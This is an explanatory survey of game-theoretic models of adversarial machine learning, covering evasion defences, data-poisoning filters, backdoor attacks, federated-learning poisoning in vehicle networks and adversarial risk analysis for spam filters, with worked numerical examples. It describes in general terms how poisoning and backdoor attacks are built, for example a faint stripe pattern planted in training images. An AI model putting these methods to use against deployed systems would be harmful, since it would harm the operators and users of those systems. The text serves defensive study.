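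For a well-known adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, whose defence lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 95.2% to 87.3%, Samsinger and colleagues estimated that the defence is worthwhile only if more than about 17% of images are altered. They also compared several versions of another defence. The undefended model was best when fewer than about 10% of images were altered, a mild version was best between 10% and 30%, and a stronger one was best above 30%. The remaining versions were never best. Samsinger and colleagues think the real share of altered images could be as low as 1%, in which case none of these defences would be worthwhile.

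That conclusion depends heavily on their assumption that all errors are equally harmful. If an error on an altered input does k times as much harm as an ordinary one, b₂ − b₁ in the threshold must be multiplied by k. In the invented example, with 1% of inputs altered, the defence is worthwhile once k reaches about 20. A bank might well lose more than 20 times as much from a successful fraud as from a wrongly blocked payment. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that owners may not need to accept this loss of accuracy if other design choices can remove the risk.

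The same rule applies to the ImageNet game for VNI-FGSM. The undefended models are 4.12 points more accurate on unaltered images and 28.15 points less accurate under attack from an undefended surrogate, so the threshold is 4.12/32.27, or about 13%. If fewer images than that are altered, the undefended model is better against either surrogate, so the defender gains nothing from secrecy. Above the threshold, secrecy can help somewhat more than it does when every image is altered. Announcing a fixed choice lowers accuracy over all images by 0.61 points when half the images are altered, compared with 0.34 when all are, because the mixture also lets the undefended model classify some of the unaltered images, on which it is more accurate.

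### When an announcement can deter the attacker

In the 2021 game, the attacker can choose not to attack, so the defender may have a reason to disclose the defence. In the example with μ = 0.75, if the defender announced that every input would go to the defended model, attacks would succeed only 55% of the time and lose money. A rational attacker would then stay away, and the defender's accuracy would be 87%, up from 80% in the simultaneous equilibrium. If the defender instead announced that it would randomly send just over half of the inputs to the defended model, it could still deter the attacker and reach almost 91% accuracy. As with the strict spam filter, the defender benefits from committing to a strategy, and the attacker has to believe the announcement.

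Deterrence works here only because the cost of attacking is high. If the break-even rate were below 0.55, the attacker would attack the defended model too, and the announcement would only help the attacker choose a surrogate. In a later study, *On the Economics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Merkle, Samsinger and the same two colleagues filled in a larger version of the game with data and solved it for a wide range of costs. They found that low-cost attacks, including transfer attacks that take only a few optimisation steps, can be worth using. They also found that, with recent attacks and defences, a rational defender would hide as much of the system as possible.

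## How is the poisoning of training data modelled as a simultaneous choice?

The attackers in the last few sections altered inputs to a trained classifier. A poisoning attacker acts earlier, by altering the training data. A careful defender filters this data before using it, for example by discarding messages that look very different from the rest. The poison is already in the data when the defender applies the filter, so the attacker seems to move first.

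Ou and Samavi (2019), in *Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, nevertheless model the two choices as simultaneous. The attacker has to place the poison without knowing how strict the filter will be. The defender holds the poisoned data but doesn't know whether anyone has attacked or which examples are poisoned. This is like the earlier example of sealed bids submitted on different days.

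This reasoning applies to the strictness of the filter but not to training. Training always responds to the poison, because the algorithm fits the classifier to whatever examples remain after filtering. *Game-Theoretic Unlearnable Example Generator* (2024) therefore uses a Stackelberg game, in which the attacker leads by making imperceptible changes to the training examples and the classifier trained on them is the follower. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), the attacker knows the defender's training procedure, the clean data and even the test set, so it can design the poison for that procedure. The paper acknowledges that a real attacker might know less.

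### Where to cut and where to put the poison

In Ou and Samavi's game, each training example is a point in space, with one coordinate per feature. The defender finds the centre of the data and chooses a radius θ for a filter, which discards every example farther than θ from the centre. The attacker has N poisoned points and decides how many to put at each distance. A poisoned point far from the centre does more damage if it survives, but the filter is more likely to remove it.

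If the attacker puts n₁ points at distance r₁, n₂ at distance r₂ and so on, the payoff is

U = Σ E(rᵢ, nᵢ) + Γ(θ),

where the sum includes only distances within the filter's radius. E is the damage from surviving poison. Γ(θ) is the harm from discarding genuine examples, which grows as the radius shrinks. The attacker wants U to be high and the defender wants it to be low, so the game is zero-sum.

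This payoff counts the loss of genuine data as a gain for the attacker, which makes more sense for someone who wants the classifier to fail for everybody than for a spammer who only wants certain messages to get through. The model also measures distance from the centre of the clean data, which the defender doesn't have. Ou and Samavi argue that if the share of poison is fairly small, the defender can estimate the centre well enough with a method that outliers hardly affect, such as a median.

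Suppose the defender always uses a radius of 10. The attacker's best response is to put all the poison just inside it. The defender would do better with a radius of 9.9, which removes all the poison and very little extra genuine data. The attacker would respond by moving the poison just inside 9.9. If this continued, the poison would eventually be so close to the centre that it did no harm. The defender would then have no reason to discard so much genuine data and would widen the radius, and the attacker would move the poison out again.

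The paper's abstract describes a proof that no pure equilibrium exists, but the actual proposition is only that one is "very unlikely". A pure equilibrium could exist only if the distance at which poison starts to do harm exactly equalled the distance at which a stricter filter stops being worthwhile.

Ou and Samavi also argue that a mixed equilibrium exists. The usual theorem for games with infinitely many options requires payoffs to change continuously, but here the damage jumps when a poisoned point crosses the filter's edge. They therefore use a 1999 theorem by Reny that allows some such jumps.

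In equilibrium, poison just inside any radius the defender might use has to be equally profitable. Let F(θ) be the probability that the defender's radius is θ or larger, so that poison at θ survives. The product

E(θ) × F(θ)

must then be the same for every radius in the mixture. If poison at one of these radii did less expected damage than at another, the attacker would never put any there. The defender could then widen that radius a little and keep more genuine data without making the attack any worse.

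### Near or far: a small example

Suppose the defender has two filters and the attacker can put the poison either far from the centre or near it. The weak filter lets all the poison through and discards no useful data. The strong filter removes far poison but not near poison, and the genuine examples it discards cost the defender 2. Surviving poison does damage of 6 if it is far and 3 if it is near. These invented numbers give the following total losses:

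| | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|
| **Far poison** | 6 | 2 |
| **Near poison** | 3 | 5 |

Against near poison, the strong filter is worse than the weak one because the defender loses genuine data and still has all the poison.

Let p be the probability that the defender uses the weak filter. The expected loss is 6p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 4p with far poison and 3p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 2p with near poison. These are equal at p = 1/2, where the loss is 4. If the attacker chooses far poison with probability q, the expected loss is 3 + 3q with the weak filter and 5 − 3q with the strong one. These are equal at q = 1/3, where the loss is again 4.

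If the defender always uses the same filter and the attacker knows which one, the defender loses 6 with the weak filter and 5 with the strong one. Choosing between them at random lowers the loss from 5 to 4.

The example also satisfies Ou and Samavi's condition. Far poison survives half the time, so its expected damage is 6 × 1/2 = 3. Near poison always survives and does 3 in damage. The strong filter adds an average loss of 1, for a total of 4.

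The defender's odds depend only on the ratio between the two damages. If the attacker had half as much poison, the damages would fall to 3 and 1.5, and even odds would still make the attacker indifferent. The defender should stop mixing only if far poison does less damage than 2, the loss from using the strong filter, because the weak filter is then always better.

This helps defenders, who rarely know how much of their data is poisoned. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) tests another filter, Trim, which discards whatever share of the data the defender tells it to treat as poison. On three real datasets with 4% poison, the paper tried assumed shares from 0 to 10%. The model's errors increased both when the assumed share was too low, which left some poison in the data, and when it was too high, which discarded useful data. A defender who mixes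 over radii still faces part of this problem, because the best radii depend on the amount of poison, even though the odds for two given filters do not.

### Can the defender learn from the poisoned data?

The filtering game is not strictly simultaneous by the earlier test, because the defender can look at the poisoned data before choosing a filter. If a fifth of the examples are poisoned and the poisoned ones are all the same distance from the centre, a count of examples at each distance might show a suspicious bump.

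In the small example, suppose the attacker puts all the poison in one place, far with probability 1/3 and near with probability 2/3. A defender who knew which place the attacker had chosen would use the strong filter against far poison and the weak one against near poison. The average loss would be 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 3, or about 2.67 instead of 4.

However, the attacker can avoid this by always placing one third of the poison far and two thirds near. If damage is proportional to the number of points, each portion does damage of 2. The loss is 2 + 2 = 4 with the weak filter, and it is also 4 with the strong filter, with 2 from the near poison and 2 for the discarded data. Seeing how the attacker has divided the poison no longer helps the defender choose a filter. The defender still has to draw one at random, because a single classifier needs a single training set.

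Dividing the poison protects the attacker only if damages add up in this way, as Ou and Samavi's algorithm assumes, and the defender can only choose a radius. A defender who could recognise the two clusters and remove only those points would do better than with either filter.

### A test on spam

Ou and Samavi fix the number of radii in the defender's mixture before computing it. Their algorithm finds the probabilities that satisfy the indifference condition, then adjusts the radii step by step to reduce the defender's total loss. Poison inside the smallest radius always survives and benefits the attacker as much as any other, so the algorithm can calculate the attack's damage from that radius alone.

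They tested the method on Spambase, a public collection of 4,601 emails, with 3,220 for training and 1,381 for testing. The classifier was a support vector machine, and the attacker controlled 20% of the training data. These are the computed mixtures and their accuracy under attack:

| Radii in the mixture | Share of data that each filter removes | Probability of each filter | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
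| **Two** | 5.8%, 15.7% | 51.2%, 48.8% | 85.6% |
| **Three** | 5.8%, 9.4%, 16.3% | About one third each | 86.1% |

Both mixtures were more accurate than every fixed filter in the test. Using four or five radii made little further difference and took much longer to compute. The gap between two and three radii was also small, about 7 of the 1,381 test emails.

The comparison with fixed filters is harder to interpret, because Ou and Samavi assumed that the attacker knew the fixed filter but not which filter the defender had drawn from the mixture. The mixture therefore had the advantage of secrecy as well as randomness. In the near-or-far game, a secret fixed filter loses 4, the same as the mixture, against an attacker who divides the poison in equilibrium proportions. If the attacker learns which filter the defender drew, the mixture loses 6 half the time and 5 half the time, which is worse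 than always using the strong filter.

As in the evasion games, a defender who randomises can let the attacker know the probabilities. The Spambase test doesn't measure how much this helps, because it includes neither a secret fixed filter nor a mixture whose draw has leaked. Ou and Samavi also used their own attacks on the same emails to estimate the damage from poisoning and the loss from filtering. A defender with no clean copy of the data would have to get these estimates another way.

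### Thresholds in a sensor network

The same problem arises when a defender combines measurements from many places and some may be false. Kallas (2025), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks*, analyses sensors that jointly determine which of two states a system is in. No training is involved, but the defender again has to decide how extreme a value must be before discarding it.

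Each sensor's reading is normally distributed with mean −μ in one state and μ in the other, and a standard deviation of 1. The sensors exchange values with their neighbours until they agree on the average, then use its sign to decide which state they are in. The attacker knows the true state and replaces some readings with a value of size Δ whose sign indicates the wrong state. With no limit on Δ, even a few false readings could outweigh all the others. Each sensor therefore discards its reading before the exchange if the size is above a threshold η.

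Kallas assumes that the attacker does not know η and the defender does not know Δ. The payoff is the probability of a wrong decision, so the game is zero-sum. Kallas simulated the network 100,000 times for each setting, with Δ and η in steps of 0.2, to find the mixed equilibria.

With μ = 1 and no attack, a network of 20 sensors would make a wrong decision about four times in a million. If the attacker corrupts each reading with probability 10%, the error rate at equilibrium is 1.76%, and at 20% it is 10.97%. Filtering keeps the network usable, but a modest number of false readings still makes errors thousands of times more common.

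At 10% corruption, the defender's thresholds are mostly just low enough to remove the attacker's values. But with a probability of about 7.5%, the defender uses a threshold of 5.6, which keeps almost every honest reading. Kallas suggests this is because large honest readings pull the average strongly towards the truth, so discarding them can do more harm than keeping the false ones. The weak filter in the near-or-far game has a similar purpose.

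### Backdoors and the risk of too much poison

A backdoor attacker must decide how much poison to use and how visible to make it. In *Strategic safeguarding*, Kallas, Le Roux and colleagues (2024) model the attack as a zero-sum game in which each side commits to a strategy once. The attacker adds a faint pattern, such as a wave of light and dark stripes, to some training images of one class and leaves their labels unchanged. The trained classifier then tends to assign other images with the pattern to that class.

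A poisoned image is a weighted average of the original image and the pattern, with weight Δ on the pattern. The defender estimates the pattern and subtracts it from incoming images at a strength the defender chooses. Suppose a pixel is 0.5, the pattern there is 1, and Δ is 0.2. The poisoned pixel is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. Subtracting the pattern at the right strength gives (0.6 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.5, the original value. Doing the same to an unaltered pixel gives (0.5 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.375. The defence can therefore damage ordinary images, and the defender in this game doesn't know which images carry the pattern.

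The attacker's payoff is the backdoor's success rate, but it drops to zero if accuracy on ordinary images falls below the minimum the defender will accept. Kallas and colleagues find that full strength is not always the best choice for either player. Putting a strong pattern in many images causes more errors but also makes the pattern easier for the defender to estimate. The players choose the strengths of the attack and the defence without knowing each other's choice, but the game is not fully simultaneous because the quality of the defender's estimate depends on what the attacker has done.

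Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, describe a similar trade-off, in which poisoning more images makes a backdoor harder to remove but easier to detect. With trusted images equal to 1% of the training data for CIFAR-10 and 2.5% for ImageNet, their defences countered every attack they tested and lowered accuracy by at most 2%. The set-up they call a game is a fixed sequence in which the attacker poisons the data and the defender then filters, trains and repairs. They use it to define and measure success, and don't look for an equilibrium.

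### Is it worth attacking or defending at all?

The attack was certain to happen in the poisoning games described so far. *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2026) lets the attacker choose not to attack and the defender choose to leave the data unprotected. In federated learning, participants train models on their own data and share only the models, which are then averaged. Here the participants are vehicles that broadcast their position, speed and acceleration, and the classifier is meant to detect false broadcasts.

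The attacker takes 10% of the genuine messages in the compromised vehicles' data and overwrites their most informative features with extreme values typical of false messages. These messages keep the label "genuine", so the classifier learns to accept such values and later accepts false messages that contain them. The attack succeeded more often as the number of compromised vehicles grew, while accuracy on unaltered messages hardly changed.

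To defend against this, the vehicles score each message labelled genuine for suspicion. A message scores higher if it resembles known false ones, has extreme values, has neighbours labelled false, fits the current model badly or is nearly identical to many others. The defence relabels the most suspicious messages as false and discards some of the rest. It kept the attack's success low without reducing ordinary accuracy.

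Let r_A be the attack's success rate without the defence and r_D its lower success rate with the defence. Attacking costs c_A and defending costs c_D. The payoffs, with the defender's first, are:

| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Defence** | −r_D − c_D, r_D − c_A | −c_D, 0 |
| **No defence** | −r_A, r_A − c_A | 0, 0 |

Defending against an attack is worthwhile if c_D is less than r_A − r_D, the reduction in the success rate. The equilibrium depends on both costs:

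| Cost of attacking | Defence costs less than r_A − r_D | Defence costs more than r_A − r_D |
|---|---|---|
| **Below r_D** | Attack, defence | Attack, no defence |
| **Between r_D and r_A** | Both players mix | Attack, no defence |
| **Above r_A** | No attack, no defence | No attack, no defence |

In the mixed region, an attack is profitable only if there is no defence, and the defence is worthwhile only if there is an attack. The equilibrium probabilities are

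P(attack) = c_D / (r_A − r_D)

P(defence) = (r_A − c_A) / (r_A − r_D).

Suppose attacks succeed 80% of the time without the defence and 20% with it, and that attacking lowers the attacker's payoff by 0.5 and defending lowers the defender's by 0.15. The attacker then attacks a quarter of the time and the defender defends half the time. Attacks succeed half the time on average, which exactly offsets the 0.5 reduction, so the attacker's expected payoff is zero. The defender still loses 0.2 on average.

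Each player's probability depends on the other player's cost. If attacking becomes more expensive, at 0.7, the attacker still attacks a quarter of the time, but the defender defends only one sixth of the time. If the cost of defending doubles to 0.3, the defender still defends half the time, but the attacker attacks twice as often. Making the defence cheaper therefore reduces attacks. Making attacks more expensive doesn't help the defender until the cost exceeds r_A and attacks stop altogether. Before that point, the defender spends less on the defence but loses just as much more to successful attacks, so the average loss in the example stays at 0.2. (A defender who could visibly commit to the defence would deter this attacker at a cost of 0.15, as in the earlier games with commitment.)

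Sagduyu and colleagues conclude that a larger gap between r_A and r_D leads to less attacking. This holds when the gap grows because the defence improves, but not when it grows because the attacker compromises more vehicles. In their results, both attacking and defending then become more common across the range of costs.

Each player has only two options, so neither can adapt its method to the other's. For example, part of the defence checks for near-identical messages, which this attack produces because it writes the same values into every message. An attacker who expected this check could vary the values slightly. Adding such options would make the game more like the choice between near and far poison. The defence also runs on each vehicle, including the compromised ones, which is plausible if the attacker has tampered with a vehicle's data but not if the attacker controls its software.

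### When the attacker sees the last filter

Many defenders collect data continually and filter it in rounds. *Interactive Trimming against Evasive Online Data Manipulation Attacks* (Fu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) treats a single round as a simultaneous game. It treats a long series of rounds as a Stackelberg game, because the attacker learns where the defender cut the data in the previous round.

These invented payoffs, with the defender's first, follow their description of a single round:

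| | Mild poison | Extreme poison |
|---|---|---|
| **Light trimming** | −3, 2 | −11, 10 |
| **Heavy trimming** | −6, 0 | −6, 0 |

Heavy trimming removes all the poison but also a lot of genuine data. The attacker never does worse with extreme poison than with mild poison, so the defender expects extreme poison and trims heavily. The defender's payoff is then −6 and the attacker's is 0, although both would prefer light trimming and mild poison. They can share this preference, unlike the players in Ou and Samavi's zero-sum game, because the attacker gains nothing when the defender discards genuine data.

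If the rounds continue indefinitely, the defender can make the bargain attractive by threatening to punish extreme poison. Fu and colleagues propose two strategies for this. In the first, called tit-for-tat, the defender trims lightly until the quality of the data falls below a standard, and heavily from then on. Suppose the attacker gains g from a round of extreme poison and g₀ from a round of mild poison, and gives the next round d times the weight of the present one. Suppose also that extreme poison goes unnoticed with probability p. Mild poison is then worth g₀/(1 − d) in total, and extreme poison is worth g/(1 − dp). With d = 0.9 and p = 0.5, these are 10g₀ and about 1.8g, so the attacker keeps to mild poison if g₀ is more than about 18% of g.

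When the data are noisy, tit-for-tat will eventually punish an attacker who has cooperated. The second strategy, elastic, therefore never ends the cooperation. Instead, it adjusts each round's cut-off according to how extreme the previous round's poison was.

Fu and colleagues trained a support vector machine on a dataset of 600 examples under a heavy attack. Its accuracy was 96.8% with clean data, 95.5% with poison and no trimming, and 95.1% and 94.9% with two fixed cut-offs. Tit-for-tat gave 96.1%, and two versions of the elastic strategy gave 95.6% and 95.7%. These differences are small, and the attackers behaved differently in each case. Those facing tit-for-tat or the elastic strategy followed the theory's rules for attackers, so part of the improvement may come from milder poison. A real attacker who planned to strike only once would have no reason to use milder poison.

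Fu and colleagues' model excludes black-box attackers, who can't find out where the defender cut in the previous round. In *StratFL*, Twarakavi and Nadendla (2026) study a repeated game closer to that case. A server averages models from several participants, some of which the attacker controls. In each round, the attacker decides how strongly to reverse these participants' updates, and the server decides how much weight to give each participant. Neither sees the other's decision, but the server tests each model on private data, and the attacker uses the published average to estimate whether the server still trusts the compromised participants.

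Twarakavi and Nadendla call the attacker the leader because the attack comes before the server chooses its weights. This is a Stackelberg game because the server also receives the altered models and can test them, and so observes part of the attacker's move. Timing alone would not be enough. This information helped the server greatly when ten participants learned to recognise handwritten digits. With StratFL, accuracy stayed above 99% even when the attacker controlled seven of them. Two standard defences that rely on a median or a trimmed average fell to 10%, no better than guessing, when the attacker controlled five. Those defences only compare the participants' models with each other, while the server in StratFL could test them on 1,000 trusted images.

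## What should a defender do who does not know the attacker's aims?

To calculate the equilibrium of a game that is not zero-sum, a defender needs to know the attacker's payoffs as well as its own. The app store had to know how much the attacker earned from each pattern of clicks, and the vehicle network's defender had to know what an attack would cost. Attackers have good reasons to hide this information, so Rios Insua and colleagues object to assuming that it is common knowledge.

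The links-or-wording game shows how a mistake about the attacker's payoffs can hurt. Suppose that disguising links costs the spammer 0.2, measured on the same scale as the chance of delivery, because new web addresses are not free. Disguised links are now worth 0.6 to the spammer against a link check and 0.1 against a wording check. The defender's losses stay the same. If p is again the probability of a link check, the spammer is indifferent when

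0.1 + 0.5p = 0.6 − 0.4p,

which gives p = 5/9 instead of 1/3. The spammer still disguises links four ninths of the time, and 7/15 of the spam still gets through. But if the defender is wrong and the disguise costs nothing, a spammer who always disguises links gets 0.3 + 0.5 × 5/9, or about 0.578, of the spam through.

The objection is weaker against the minimax guarantee, because the cap of 7/15 holds whatever the spammer pays or wants. Knowing the attacker's aims matters to a defender who hopes to do better than the guarantee.

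### Private types and a common prior

John Harsanyi showed in 1967 how to analyse games in which players have private information. Each player has a type that only that player knows, and it determines the player's utility and beliefs about the outcome. Before the game, both players assign the same probabilities π(τ_D, τ_A), called the common prior, to the possible combinations of the defender's type τ_D and the attacker's type τ_A.

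A strategy is now a function that gives a choice for every type the player might have. When the defender's type is τ_D, a pair of strategies d and a gives it the expected utility

ψ_D(d(τ_D), a, τ_D) = ∫∫ u_D(d(τ_D), θ, τ_D) p_D(θ | d(τ_D), a(τ_A), τ_D) π(τ_A | τ_D) dτ_A dθ.

This averages over the outcome θ, as in the basic template, and also over the attacker's possible types. The attacker's expected utility ψ_A has the same form. A Bayes-Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies d* and a* for which

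ψ_D(d*(τ_D), a*, τ_D) ≥ ψ_D(d(τ_D), a*, τ_D) for every type τ_D and every d

ψ_A(d*, a*(τ_A), τ_A) ≥ ψ_A(d*, a(τ_A), τ_A) for every type τ_A and every a.

Each type of each player must therefore do as well as it can against the opponent's whole strategy.

Suppose 60% of spammers lose 0.2 from their payoff when they disguise links, and the other 40% lose nothing. The first group prefers to disguise links only when p, the probability that the defender checks links, is above 5/9, and the second group only when p is above 1/3. The defender is indifferent between the checks when four ninths of all spam has disguised links. The second group makes up only 40% of spammers, slightly less than four ninths, so some of the first group must disguise links too, which they will do only if p is at least 5/9. In equilibrium, the defender checks links with probability 5/9, the second group always disguises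 links, and the first group does so 2/27 of the time. As before, 7/15 of the spam gets through.

If the costly group made up 55% of spammers instead of 60%, the other group could supply all the disguised links. The defender's equilibrium probability would then jump directly from 5/9 to 1/3.

Harsanyi's approach removes the need to know the opponent's payoffs but still requires a lot of common knowledge. In the example, the spammers must know that the defender assigns the costly group a probability of 60%, and the defender must know that they know. Rios Insua and colleagues point out that the players' beliefs about all the other uncertainties, such as how often each disguise works, must also be common knowledge, and they consider this unrealistic too.

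### A prior over the attacker's goal

*Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems* (Großhans, Sawade and colleagues, 2013) applied the idea to regression, in which a model predicts a number instead of a class. The defender expresses what it knows about the attacker's goal as a prior. The paper gives conditions under which the game has exactly one Bayesian equilibrium, but only for squared costs. *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games* (Guo, Jordan and Lin, 2021) extended the result to a broader class of smooth, convex costs.

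With squared costs, the attacker wants the prediction for each example to be close to a target z, and minimises

c(wᵀẋ − z)² + ‖ẋ − x‖².

The attacker knows how important the target is to it, a value c, but the defender has only a prior for c. In equilibrium, the defender's weights minimise its average loss under this prior, and the attacker's changes to the examples are the best response to those weights for each value of c. If the prior puts all its probability on a single value, the result is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. The Nash prediction game had a similar unknown, the sender's penalty for changing mail, which the researchers could not estimate and had to set by hand.

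The spread of the prior matters as well as its average. If s is the original prediction, the best attack changes it to

s′ = (s + c‖w‖²z) / (1 + c‖w‖²).

Suppose that ‖w‖² and s are both 1, and that the attacker wants a prediction of 0. If c is 1, the attack lowers the prediction to 1/2. If c is equally likely to be 0 or 2, its average is still 1, but the prediction stays at 1 half the time and falls to 1/3 the other half. A defender who replaces c with its average therefore prepares for a prediction of 1/2, which never occurs in this second case.

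Guo and colleagues tested this on Spambase, the emails from the poisoning experiments, with spam labelled 1 and other mail 0. They trained on 500 emails and tested on another 500, averaging the results over ten random splits. They compared the Bayesian equilibrium with the Nash equilibrium for the prior's average and with ridge regression, which fits a linear model with a penalty on large weights. The other two methods had fairly low errors when the prior's variance was low, but failed when it was high. The Bayesian equilibrium did better at high variance, at least when they computed it with their own algorithm.

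The attacker in this test calculated an equilibrium strategy from separate data without seeing the trained model, so the test fits a simultaneous game. However, the researchers drew the attacker's values of c from the same prior that the defender used, so the experiment measures the benefit of having the right prior but not the harm of having a wrong one.

Other researchers have used Bayesian games to study classifiers. In *Playing to Learn Better* (2020), the defender has several classifiers, each trained on attacks of a different strength, and the attacker sends queries and chooses how strongly to alter them. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* includes a credit card fraud game whose distributions come from real transactions.

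### Advice for one player

Adversarial risk analysis drops the common prior and advises only the defender. The defender treats the attacker's choice as an uncertain event and forecasts it. If π_D(a) is the defender's probability that the attacker will choose attack a, the defender should choose

d* = argmax_d ∫∫ u_D(d, θ) p_D(θ | d, a) π_D(a) dθ da.

The utilities and outcome probabilities in this formula are the defender's own. The difficult part is estimating π_D(a), especially for an attacker who has never attacked before.

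Rios Insua and colleagues have the defender work it out by modelling the attacker's decision. They assume that the attacker also maximises expected utility, using a utility function u_A, outcome probabilities p_A and beliefs π_A(d) about the defence. The defender doesn't know any of these, but can put a probability distribution over each. Writing the uncertain versions in capitals, the attacker's choice becomes the random quantity

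A = argmax_a ∫ [∫ U_A(a, θ) P_A(θ | d, a) dθ] Π_A(d) dd.

In practice, the defender draws a utility function, outcome probabilities and beliefs for the attacker, then calculates that attacker's best attack. The defender repeats this a thousand times and estimates π_D(a) as the share of draws in which attack a was best.

In the links-or-wording game, suppose the defender thinks that the spammer expects either check with equal chance. The spammer would then expect disguised links to succeed 55% of the time and disguised wording 40%. If disguising links costs nothing, links are the better choice. If it costs 0.2, they are worth only 0.35, and the spammer disguises the wording. The defender gives the cost a probability of 0.6, so it predicts disguised links 40% of the time. A link check then lets through

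0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.44

of the spam, and a wording check lets through 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.48. The defender should check links every time.

If the prediction is right, the defender does slightly better than the equilibrium figure of 0.467, but if every spammer disguises links instead, 0.8 of the spam gets through.

The defender in the Bayes-Nash equilibrium had the same beliefs about the spammers' costs but mixed the two checks, because the spammers could work out what the defender would do. This defender believes that they cannot, and so has no reason to randomise. Once π_D is fixed, the expected result of a mixture is a weighted average of the expected results of the two checks, so it can't be better than both.

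### What the spammer thinks the defender thinks

This example depends heavily on the belief that the spammer considers the two checks equally likely, which is the hardest part to justify. A spammer's expectations about the filter depend on what the spammer thinks the defender knows. To predict the spammer, the defender therefore has to consider how the spammer predicts the defender, which depends on how the spammer thinks the defender predicts the spammer, and so on.

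Rios Insua and colleagues connect this regress to level-k thinking, an idea they credit to Stahl and Wilson (1994). A level-0 player does not reason about the opponent. A level-1 player chooses a best response to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on. In the example, the level-0 filter picks a check by tossing a coin, the level-1 spammer responds to that, and the defender is at level 2.

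A level-3 spammer expects a link check, and disguising links is then the better choice even at a cost of 0.2. The next levels are:

| Defender's level | Prediction about the spam | Defender's choice | Share that gets through if the prediction is right | Share that gets through if the spammer foresees the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 40% disguised links | Check links | 0.44 | 0.8 |
| **4** | All disguised links | Check wording | 0.3 | 0.6 |
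| **6** | All disguised wording | Check links | 0.2 | 0.8 |

From there, the defender's choice alternates between the two checks forever, just as the players' best responses cycled when neither could randomise. Thinking further ahead helps the defender only if it ends up exactly one level above the spammer.

Rios Insua and colleagues recommend stopping at the level where the defender no longer has the information to continue, and using a non-informative distribution there. Such a distribution is meant to represent having no knowledge, but there can be more than one way of doing this. The defender in the example assumed that the spammer expects each check with probability 1/2. It could instead assume that the spammer has some definite expectation p and that every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Spammers with free disguises would then choose links with probability 2/3 (when p is above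 1/3), and the others with probability 4/9 (when p is above 5/9). The overall prediction is

0.4 × 2/3 + 0.6 × 4/9 = 8/15,

or about 53% disguised links. The defender should now check the wording every time, and again expects 0.44 of the spam to get through. Two reasonable ways of expressing ignorance about the spammer's expectations lead to opposite choices.

When the same players meet repeatedly, the defender can use experience to choose a level. Rios Insua and colleagues describe one method in which the defender keeps several models of the opponent, assigns each a probability, and raises it for those that correctly predict the opponent's moves.

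The game of Chicken illustrates the benefit of modelling an opponent. If both players yield, each gets 0. If only one yields, that player gets −2 and the other gets 1. If neither yields, both get −4. Two programs that learned only from their own rewards did not converge well. A program that also estimated how often its opponent yielded reached the equilibrium in which it earns 1 and the opponent yields. But that opponent learned only from its own rewards, and one that modelled the program in turn might have been harder to force into yielding.

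### A filter that reasons backwards from the message

Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach*, turned the method into a spam filter, which they call ACRA. Where naive Bayes looks only at the received message x′, ACRA also considers every message x that a spammer might have turned into x′. If all errors are equally bad, it labels x′ as spam when

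P(spam) Σ P(x becomes x′) P(x | spam) > P(legitimate) P(x′ | legitimate).

The sum runs over the possible originals, including x′ itself in case the spammer changed nothing. The defender estimates the probability that x becomes x′ by simulating the spammer's decision.

Suppose that spam and legitimate mail are equally common, and that without an attack, the words "refund" and "seminar" appear together with probability 0.001 in spam and 0.004 in legitimate mail. Naive Bayes then lets a message with both words through. Spam that contains only "refund" has a probability of 0.02. If a spammer would add "seminar" to such a message half the time, this adds 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 to the probability of seeing both words in spam. That alone is more than twice 0.004, so ACRA labels the message spam even if spammers rarely leave a message unaltered.

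Naveiro and colleagues tested the filter on Spambase. They represented each email by the presence or absence of 54 words, trained on 75% of the emails and tested on the rest, and repeated this 100 times with different splits. The spammer could add at most one word to each spam message. Each message that got through was worth 5 to the spammer, each blocked one was worth −5, and adding a word cost 0.5. These were the average results:

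| Filter and test mail | Accuracy | Spam missed | Legitimate mail flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive Bayes, unaltered** | 88.6% | 19% | 6.8% |
| **Naive Bayes, altered** | 76.1% | 50% | 6.8% |
| **ACRA, altered** | 91.9% | 17.7% | 1.9% |

(The paper prints the rate for legitimate mail flagged by naive Bayes as 0.680, which is impossible given the filter's accuracy. A rate of 0.068 fits.)

ACRA was more accurate on altered mail than naive Bayes was on unaltered mail, mainly because it flagged much less legitimate mail. The simulated spammer lost so little by adding a word that it almost always did so. ACRA therefore gave little weight to the possibility that a suspicious message was unaltered spam, and cleared many legitimate messages that naive Bayes had flagged. This helps only if real spammers also alter nearly all their messages.

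When the spammer could add two words, a faster version of ACRA had an accuracy of 90.4% on Spambase, compared with 72.4% for naive Bayes. Its accuracy was 82.4% on Enron-Spam, compared with 53.4% for naive Bayes, and 95.8% on Ling-Spam, compared with 80.0%. Naive Bayes missed every altered spam message in Enron-Spam and Ling-Spam.

The faster version reduces the computation ACRA needs. An attacker who could add or remove any of the 54 words could turn a message into any of 2⁵⁴ others, too many to check. Even with few possible originals, ACRA has to simulate the spammer's decision many times for each. In the one-word test, checking a random half of the originals lowered accuracy only from 91.9% to 90.5%, while checking a tenth lowered it to 84.1%.

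### How much did the defender know?

The spammer in these tests was what Naveiro and colleagues call a worst-case adversary, who knows the probability that the defender would label each altered message as spam. Because this is information about the defender's choice, the test is closer to a sequential game than to a simultaneous one, and in that respect it was harder for the defender than a true black-box attack. But the researchers altered the test emails once and ran both filters on them, so nobody searched for messages that would fool the finished ACRA filter in particular.

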